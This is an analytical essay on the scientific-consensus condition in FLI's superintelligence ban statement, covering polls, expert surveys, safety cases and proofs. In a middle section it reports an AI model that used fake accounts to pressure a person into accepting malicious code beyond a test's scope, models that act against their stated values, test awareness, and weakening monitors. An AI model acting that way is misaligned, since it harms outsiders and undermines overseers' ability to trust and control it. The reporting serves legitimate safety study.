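# Scientific consensus as a condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence

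## What the Statement says and what its first condition requires

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence open letter, on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. The prohibition is "not lifted before there is", first, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and, second, "strong public buy-in". Meeting the first condition, the consensus condition, would therefore not be enough to lift the ban.

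In a short preamble, FLI describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat every mathematician and programmer but negotiated badly would not meet this definition. FLI also writes favorably about ordinary AI tools in the preamble.

The signatories include people who agree on little else. Among the AI researchers are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Other signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the Pope's adviser on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the end of that October, also lists researchers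 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Growth slowed after the first weeks. By July 2026 the Statement's own page showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's index of open letters gives 134,015 for the same text, but the lower figure is probably safer to use. Anyone may sign, so neither total measures opinion among scientists.

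In March 2023, FLI asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its letter also said that labs should develop powerful systems only once "we" are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, but it did not specify whose confidence counted. The 2025 Statement does specify this, at least roughly, and replaces the six-month minimum with conditions that could take any length of time to meet.

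The Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* between the two, in May 2023. Its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a ban or any other specific policy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed.

### The condition word by word

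A **"broad"** consensus need not be unanimous, but it requires more than a majority. The word suggests agreement across groups, including university researchers and company staff, people who fear extinction and people who find that fear overblown, and presumably people in more than one country. Near-unanimous agreement within one developer's safety team would be strong but narrow. FLI did not say how many dissenters would be too many.

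**"Scientific consensus"** makes the condition depend on what scientists believe about superintelligence, which may differ from whether it is safe to build. If it were safe but researchers stayed split, the ban would continue for no good reason. Researchers might also agree that it is safe and be wrong, and then the condition would be met without giving any protection. The condition implicitly assumes that agreement among people who study the problem is the best visible sign of safety that anyone will have. The phrase also doesn't specify which sciences count. Machine learning researchers are an obvious choice, but the next two words raise questions that they have no special training to answer.

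"Will be done" is a prediction about how people will behave, which makes it a much stronger claim than "can be done". Suppose researchers found a training method that reliably produced controllable systems but doubled the cost. Every scientist might then agree that developers *can* build superintelligence safely. Many could still doubt that every company would pay double, that a government in a hurry would wait, or that thieves would use a stolen copy safely. To agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, scientists would also need evidence about competition, security and enforcement.

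The forecast concerns a world in which the ban has ended, so scientists would have to judge the technology together with whatever rules replace the ban. They might accept superintelligence built by one closely inspected project but reject it if five competing companies were racing to build it with the same methods. The word "will" also has no probability attached, so it's unclear whether a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% agrees that development will be safe.

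"Safely and controllably" sets two requirements, and a system could meet one without the other. An AI that obeyed whoever held it would be controllable, but it would not be safe if a dictator held it. One that treated people well but that nobody could correct or switch off might be safe for as long as its good conduct lasted, without being controllable. It is less clear what "safely" covers, because the concerns in the preamble range from human extinction and national security to economic obsolescence and the loss of dignity and civil liberties. If it covers only the catastrophic risks, scientists have a hard but recognisable technical question to answer. If it covers the whole list, much of the question is political and seems better addressed through the public buy-in condition.

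The words "not lifted before" put the burden of proof on people who want to build superintelligence. Their opponents don't have to show that it is dangerous. If scientists stay divided, or if nobody does the research that might unite them, the ban continues. The objection that nobody can show safety in advance therefore matters a great deal, because if it is right, a conditional ban is permanent. The wording also makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban after both were met and still be consistent with the Statement.

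FLI did not say who has the authority to declare that the consensus condition has been met, and it did not prescribe a survey, vote or expert panel. This omission helps keep the ban in place, because its supporters can always reply that a claimed consensus is not broad enough yet. But a government that wants to build superintelligence could also appoint a friendly panel and announce its own consensus.

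### How paraphrases change the test

Few people repeat the condition exactly, and FLI itself did not. Its launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes a ban that lasts until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". That wording covers only the technology, and omits the scientific consensus and the forecast about how developers will act. The release also loosens the definition of superintelligence to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which would bring weaker systems under the ban. It prints the full sentence further down, but AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) quoted the release's paraphrase and attributed it to the open letter.

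Other outlets made smaller changes that matter as much. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quoted the condition as "can be developed safely and controllably", where the original has "will be done". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) quoted the condition correctly but opened by describing a ban that lasts until the technology "can be deployed safely". Under that wording, a company could arguably build a superintelligence and keep it in the laboratory, which a ban on *development* forbids.

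The change from "will" to "can" then appeared on FLI's own side. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI, Bengio and Russell endorsed, repeats the condition with the words "can be done safely and controllably". The change may not have been meant to alter the condition, but a technical breakthrough could satisfy the 2026 wording without satisfying the 2025 wording.

The same looseness affects the opinion poll that FLI released with the Statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition. One item then covered their "Opinion on how advanced AI should be developed".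 Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) sorts the answers for superhuman AI as follows:

- 64% were "not bought in". They would either rule the technology out for good or have it "developed only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe".
- 16% were "bought in", meaning that they favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
- 16% were "ambiguous".

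The 64% includes 30% who want nobody ever to develop superhuman AI. The other 34% or so hold something like the Statement's position, a ban that can end. Bryson Gillette's description of this group mentions confirming that the technology is safe but does not mention scientists.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the 64% in more than one way. The highlights of its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describe them as people who want superhuman AI "proven safe and controllable" first, or never built. Further down the same page, they are people who want no development until there is "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", or none at all. The press release mentions scientific agreement but leaves out the option of never building it. The poll is therefore decent evidence that most Americans oppose building superintelligence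 now, but weak evidence that they would accept scientific consensus as the test for going ahead.

The 5% in FLI's summary is the share who want development "as quickly as possible", which FLI equates with support for the status quo. Roughly another 11% would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which is arguably also the status quo. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said in the press release that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes everyone who was ambiguous or unsure.

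A later survey came much closer to the Statement's wording. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely US voters rated a series of principles in February 2026. One principle would keep superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree that its development "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly backs it. Of those surveyed, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. This is the better result to cite for the consensus condition, although the item uses "can" instead of "will" and combines both of the Statement's conditions in one question.

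The Statement does not say who would certify the scientific consensus. In the 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette asked a related question about who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and the companies that develop AI came fourth.

### What the signatories take it to mean

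People can sign a sentence this short and still read it differently. Russell, in a comment for the press release, said that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On this reading, the Statement resembles the licensing of medicines or aircraft, where a company may sell a product once it has shown that the product is safe enough. The comparison is apt for the burden of proof but less so for the rest, because a drug company has to satisfy a regulator with known standards, and the Statement has neither a regulator nor standards.

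Bengio said that scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment here means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. His standard is stricter than Russell's "adequate" measures, and it settles part of the question about scope, since a system that obeyed a criminal would not meet it. But it covers only the design, and the Statement's phrase "will be done" also requires someone to make sure that every developer uses the safe design.

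Other signatories differ over whether the condition could be met and whose knowledge matters. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If that is right, no honest consensus could lift the ban. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wanted the technology held back until "developers and their funders" know that it cannot escape human control. Developers and funders have the most to gain from concluding that it can't, and a consensus among outside scientists would presumably check them.

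The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, argued that all this is too much to expect of the text. Mowshowitz signed it as a statement of principle meant to create common knowledge, a purpose also given in the preamble. Many people already oppose a rush to superintelligence, and the signatures let each of them see that the others do too. On this view, the principle means in practice that, under anything like present conditions, nobody should take an action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence until they have made a strong case for it. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever *prove* a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

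The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign. Ball said he would not have protested a flat "never", but "until proven safe" seemed unworkable because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. That phrase, like other paraphrases of the Statement, leaves out the requirement for scientific consensus. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised by the objection, having thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

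Tegmark answered Ball with the example of child labour, saying that people were right to call for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's example supports Mowshowitz's reading because it shows that a call for a ban can come before its definitions. It helps less with the consensus condition, because a ban on child labour does not end when experts agree about something, so nobody has to decide whether experts agree. Legislators who have since drafted bills to ban superintelligence can't leave that decision out so easily.

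## What evidence could meet the condition before superintelligence exists

Dean Ball's worry that existing research could not continue under a conditional ban points to a real difficulty. The most direct evidence about a superintelligence would come from building one, which the ban forbids. Evidence for the consensus condition therefore has to come from mathematics, weaker systems, or an argument that combines the two.

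Most of Ball's critics did not address which research could continue under a ban. In Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, the blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because specific plans can follow once people know that others care. Alexander also asked why even the version of the ban that Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball agreed that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense, but thought Alexander was describing a different policy from the Statement's. Kokotajlo's surprise and Tegmark's child-labour example don't settle the question of permitted research either.

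A commentator named Simeon came closer, arguing that societies already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz, who asks only for an acceptable level of risk, rejected the claim that developers can prove safety in advance. Requiring only acceptable risk changes what scientists would have to agree on, because someone has to set and defend a numerical limit. Mowshowitz also noted that the Statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within a few years, so if they are right, a reasonable ban would barely affect AI development in that time. This is a decent answer to Ball for now, but it gets weaker as the systems that researchers want to test come closer to superintelligence.

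### Proofs and designs meant to be safe

A mathematical guarantee needs a formal description of the system, an exact statement of the property it should have, and a proof that a computer can check. If the description is accurate, the proof covers every case within its scope, including cases nobody thought to test.

The usual objection was that proofs about real software took experts years. That objection is now much weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the limits of these guarantees. They show only that 239 test programs, which feed data into the libraries, finish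 without a crash or a memory error for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

The main obstacle to proving a superintelligence safe is probably stating the right property to prove. "Does not harm people" has no exact meaning, unlike "does not crash" for a program. A proof that a system never manipulates an official would need a formal definition of manipulation and a model of the official. The system is also harder to describe than the libraries, which programmers wrote line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody can yet read the system's aims from those numbers.

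One response is to choose a design that leaves less to prove. Bengio, who reads the condition as a demand for designs incapable of harm, co-wrote a July 2026 paper on a "disinterested" AI predictor, one with no stake in what it predicts. Even if such a design worked, someone could connect the predictor to tools that let it act, or a competitor could build something else. Both possibilities matter because the Statement says "will be done." Proofs may be more useful for the ordinary software around an AI, such as the program that confines it or the mechanism that shuts it down. Proving that this software has no memory errors would close some escape routes, but the AI could still persuade a person to let it out.

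### Tests on weaker systems

The second route is to test existing models, ideally over several generations, and extrapolate to superintelligence. Tests show what a system does, which a proof about a simplified description of it may miss. But showing that a failure rate is low requires a lot of testing, even under ideal conditions.

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure would therefore show only that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Even that rate might be too high, because a system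 that failed once in 10,000 tasks and did a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

Nobody can run such a series on a first superintelligence before it exists, and trials on its predecessors measure the predecessors' failure rates. Even if somebody built it, 30,000 runs of one model would not be independent in the relevant sense. They would all share the same trained network, so a flaw that appears only when the system has a real chance to take control could be missing from every test and then appear everywhere at once. Testers also have to stage the danger because they can't let a real catastrophe happen, and staged dangers are representative only if the system responds to them as it would to real ones.

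Recent evidence casts doubt on that assumption. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that it was tested without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

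To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with a simulated internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these added, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. A model's answers about its values therefore seem to be a poor guide to what it will do during a long task.

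The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. Some of this may be progress, but the researchers think that part of the improvement may come from the model being more aware that it might be in an alignment test, since models that reason this way generally don't attack. They found more of this awareness in newer Anthropic models. They also left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training or test awareness explains the better behaviour. They disagree even though they had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, which suggests that clean test results may not produce agreement by themselves.

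Earlier in the year, though, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment. Realistic tests were therefore possible, at least for the models of that time, but it is much less clear that they would be possible for a system that outperforms all humans, including the people who design the tests. Good behaviour in a test becomes harder to interpret as models improve, but bad behaviour would still be good evidence of danger. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking it seriously even when a model says that it is in a simulation.

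### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. It starts from a top claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe in this laboratory over the next three months", and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. A safety case for a superintelligence could combine proofs about the software confining it, tests on its predecessors, monitoring, and limits on what it may do.

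Combining evidence helps only if the parts don't fail together. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts would together fail once in 10,000 if the failures were independent. If the same skill at deception defeats both, the combined failure rate stays close to 1 in 100. Monitoring is currently a weak part of that evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

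Existing safety cases are far from meeting the condition. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its models could not cause severe harm in internal use by scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims, because they were not stealthy enough and knew too little about their own situation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that this case left some reasons for doubt unresolved and depended on Google's own oversight. They expect arguments from inability to stop working for the most capable systems. By definition, no such argument could apply to a superintelligence. A case could instead claim that the AI causes no harm in any setting because it is aligned, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such case for any commercially available model.

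### Whether anyone understands the argument

Barrett and colleagues are mainly concerned that writing a good safety case no longer shows that its writers understand the system, because deadlines now cut scrutiny short and AI can write a coherent case that no person understands. They propose two documents that would let an outsider assess that understanding.

The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why current understanding is enough for a particular decision. It extends the safety case by examining whether the argument is coherent, what evidence supports it, and whether it fits with knowledge from outside the project. It also lists the argument's simplifications and assesses whether each is true enough for the decision. One simplification is to treat an AI's ability to hide its actions as equivalent to a human's.

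The decision-maker then writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, the decision-maker must show they can explain it, reason about it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. They mark which parts they can reconstruct themselves and which they take on trust, and give reasons for that trust. They also list what they don't understand. If the decision depends on something on that list, they must learn to understand it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

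In the first trial, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing roles at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent to write its code. The team could not make a case for the deployment as first proposed, so they added controls and changed the decision to whether the company should invest in further controls and evidence. That decision depends on the team's target of 1 in 10,000 for the risk of unacceptable harm, but they found that nobody had derived the number. The sample register lists its derivation as "not at all" understood.

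This is useful evidence that the method exposes gaps. It is weaker evidence that the method can identify who understands a system, because the team designed the comprehension tests but did not take them. The people who ran the trial had also helped develop the method.

The second trial is closer to the Statement. The team applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause catastrophe. They could lay out the argument, but suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious objections to it. They then sorted safety claims by how far people can observe and test the system, as follows:

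| System | How people can evaluate a safety claim |
|---|---|
| Exists and can be tested directly | Check the answer against the system |
| Exists but cannot be tested exhaustively | Check part of the answer and state the remaining doubt |
| Not yet built, but of a known kind | Judge the argument against precedent and established theory |
| Unprecedented, like superintelligence | Judge the reasoning and the process that produced agreement |

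They write that evaluation in the last row is "more akin to scientific consensus and peer review". This partly supports the Statement's choice of test, since consensus may be roughly what remains when nobody can check the answer. But that consensus could be weak, because scientific agreement usually gets its authority from predictions that could have failed, and agreement about an unprecedented system would rest much more on argument. Trusting experts is also harder to justify when nobody has experience with such a system.

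Barrett and colleagues advise decision-makers to move the system into a testable category, through iterative development or gradual deployment. Ball's objection applies more strongly here, because the most informative experiments would use systems just short of superintelligence, and nobody knows where that line is. Because of this uncertainty, a treaty drafted by Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Under that wording, much existing research would probably have to stop. The Statement's wording leaves room for that research, but it also lets researchers approach the line without knowing where it is.

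### Whether control is impossible in principle

If nobody could ever control a superintelligence, the condition would amount to a permanent ban. The most formal argument that control is impossible comes from computer science, and Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a version of it in 2021. It starts with a hypothetical checker that can always tell whether a program would harm people. Someone could take any program and add an instruction to do something harmful as soon as the program finishes. By running the checker on the combined program, they would learn whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs, so such a checker cannot exist.

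The argument is valid, but it applies only to a checker that must work on every program, whereas developers need assurance about one program, which they get to choose. For much the same reason, no method can decide for every program whether it will crash, yet Claude proved that particular programs do not crash within stated limits. Developers could discard any design they can't verify. Moreover, the Statement calls for safety and control, which need not mean certainty. Under Mowshowitz's standard of acceptable risk, a small remaining doubt would not block consensus.

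A less formal argument says that people can't control what they can't understand, and that a superintelligence would understand people far better than they understood it. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a simple program can verify a proof that no human could have found. People can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as when a chess player can't guess an engine's next move but still expects it to win because the player knows its aim. Predicting what a superintelligence would achieve in this way requires knowing its aims, and current training methods don't let people inspect them. Even Yudkowsky and Soares limit their central claim to current techniques, which leaves open that other techniques might work.

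The impossibility arguments therefore don't show that the condition can never be met. If one did succeed, a permanent ban would be the right result. The harder case for the Statement's supporters is a superintelligence that is safe but that nobody can show to be safe in advance, because no permitted research would then end the ban.

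## How agreement among scientists could be measured

Even with good evidence about superintelligence, someone would have to find out whether scientists accept it. FLI did not specify how to measure agreement or how much would be enough. The four usual ways to establish a scientific consensus are surveys of experts, counts of the positions taken in published papers, assessment reports by appointed panels, and signed statements. These methods measure different things, so they can show different levels of agreement among the same scientists.

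### The four methods

A survey measures what respondents believe, or at least what they are willing to report, while a count of papers measures what scientists publish. In climate science the two methods give roughly the same result. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) cites several results of 97% or higher for the claim that humans are warming the planet, although the leading survey had a response rate of only 25%.

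The historian Naomi Oreskes looked at 928 climate abstracts from 1993 to 2003 and found none that disagreed with the claim that humans are causing global warming, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scientific consensus*. But when John Cook and colleagues rated about 12,000 climate abstracts in 2013, two-thirds expressed no view on the cause of warming. Of the remaining third, 97% agreed that humans are causing it. Counting papers would probably work badly for superintelligence, because hardly anyone publishes a position on whether its development "will be done safely and controllably".

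An assessment report shows what a chosen group can agree to write after reviewing the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, picks its authors from nominees of governments and observer organisations, and in 2021 those authors called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Authors have to answer each other's objections, which no survey requires. But the result depends heavily on who picks the authors, and governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

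Signatures show only how many people were willing to endorse a text, because nobody counts those who declined. Nearly 2,000 people have signed a declaration that there is no climate emergency. Vickers and colleagues point out that the world has at least 10 million scientists, loosely defined, so even 10,000 such signatures would be compatible with 99.9% of scientists disagreeing. The same reasoning applies to the signatures on the Statement.

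### A poll of 20,000 scientists

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, argued in a 2022 article for Oxford University Press that a claim is an established fact once more than 95% of scientists internationally agree on it. He also required that the scientific community be large and diverse and that the agreement come from scientific work. According to Vickers, no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned.

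The 2024 paper describes a way to measure such agreement. In June 2023, a team of 30 philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to take a "10 second survey". Nearly all of the scientists received the invitation from a colleague at their own institution. Respondents rated a single statement, that science has put the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt", on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The response rate was 33.9%, which is high for this kind of survey, and 93.2% of the 6,807 respondents agreed.

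So a claim about as secure as any in medicine fell short of the 95% threshold. Some respondents may have thought that nothing in science is beyond doubt, or disagreed just to be contrary. The wording probably mattered too. At Argentina's national research council, agreement was only 78%, but it rose above 99% in a smaller follow-up that used a Spanish sentence without the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt".

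Vickers and colleagues now advise against relying on a fixed score. Analysts can choose whether to drop neutral answers and whether to give strong answers double weight, and these two choices alone produce four different percentages from the same data. The team suggests using the COVID-19 result as a baseline instead. A similar statement that scored around 93% when polled in the same way would count as a solid consensus. This seems a better test for the consensus condition than 95%, because it allows for the noise in any large poll.

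Halfway through the poll, 95.2% of 4,505 respondents had agreed. The final figure was 93.2%, so only about 89% of the 2,302 later respondents agreed. If slow responders agree less, people who never responded may agree less still.

### What surveys of AI researchers have asked

None of the main recent surveys of AI researchers included the Statement's question. Their questions were about catastrophe, worries or policy, and it is hard to infer from the answers whether researchers think development will be safe.

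The closest is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey of its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They did so for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is merely a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, which comes close to superintelligence. The median answers were:

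| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A median of 10% means at least half of the experts put the risk at 10% or more, which is hard to reconcile with a consensus on safety. However, the question leaves out any loss of control that kills fewer people, and the institute's summary doesn't give the number of experts or the response rate.

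The most quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question of the October 2023 survey, they asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

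Other groups gave far higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% for an audience at Harvard that was asked nearly the same question before the event. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* explains part of the difference by pointing out that people who think human-level AI is far off have less reason to become safety leaders.

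The largest recent survey seems to show the opposite, but it asked what worries researchers most about AI, rather than how likely they think any harm is. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the focus on speculative risks, but a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% could still worry most about misinformation. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has progressed rapidly since then.

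Researchers also dispute the methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a related complaint about alarmism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered common criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Both sides have views about what the results ought to show, which is a good reason for them to agree on the question before anyone runs a poll to test whether the consensus condition has been met.

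*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller study, examines the disagreement about control more closely. It surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% of all respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Many experts voting on whether superintelligence is safe would therefore not know one of the main arguments that it isn't.

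Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A headline figure is weaker evidence than a published questionnaire, and people can want a slowdown for reasons other than safety. Still, the result gives no sign of a consensus that would lift a ban.

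### What the international panels report

Two international bodies already write something like an IPCC assessment for AI. The countries at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley, in England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content.

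Two reports on AI safety describe disagreement among experts about the likelihood of loss of control, which might happen if AI systems could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. In Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, experts' views on the likelihood "vary widely". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also recorded a lack of expert consensus on the likelihood, although it quoted the previous International AI Safety Report on a "broad consensus" that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose the risk.

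The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that members have three-year terms and come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes their role as scientific, not regulatory.

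The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July. Its members write that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. The Statement uses almost the same phrase, but the panel's describes general support for a long document, with no count of how many members agree with any single claim. On control, the panel writes, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that current oversight can't adequately detect a model that hides its capabilities or intentions.

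If the consensus condition depended on this panel, it would not be met today. But the two reports don't independently confirm each other, because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He also signed the Statement. A government that wanted to lift the ban would surely point out these roles, and opponents of lifting it would raise a similar objection if the chair were from an AI company.

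### The same answers, different percentages

Measured agreement can depend heavily on whether nonrespondents are counted. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 experts whether superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and 300 answer, of whom 270 agree. That is 90% of respondents but 27% of those asked. The views of the other 700 are unknown, so true support among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

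Reporting only the lower figure would be unfair, because by that measure under a third of the scientists in the COVID-19 poll would count as agreeing that a virus causes the disease. But the 90% figure relies on the assumption that the 700 experts who didn't answer think like those who did. The pollster could test this by pressing a random sample of them for an answer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 company researchers and 500 independent ones all answer. If 80% of the company researchers and 50% of the independent ones agree, the total is 65%. Excluding the company researchers would lower it to 50%, and doubling their number would raise it to 70%, without anyone changing their mind. Reporting the two groups separately would avoid this problem, and a "broad" consensus should arguably require high agreement in each.

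### Who counts as an expert

Vickers and colleagues left industry scientists out of their poll, partly because few have public email addresses. Doing the same for AI would exclude many of the people who know the most capable systems best, but including them would give a vote to people whose income may depend on the answer. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI risks. But people with a financial stake don't always play down the danger. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) reported a warning from inside one of the leading companies. Independent researchers can have stakes too, if their grants or reputations depend on the danger being real.

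It is also hard to decide which fields to poll. Vickers and colleagues prefer a wide pool, because people have used the label "true expert" to exclude important voices. The choice of fields made little difference in their poll, since even among physicists 93.5% agreed about the cause of COVID-19. It would probably matter more for superintelligence, where the forecast also depends on competition, security and enforcement. In a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control within 10 years, with no way to regain it (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*). These practitioners know more than most machine learning researchers about how states compete, but presumably less about how to control a neural network. It might be better to ask each field about its own part of the claim than to add up everyone's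 votes on the whole claim.

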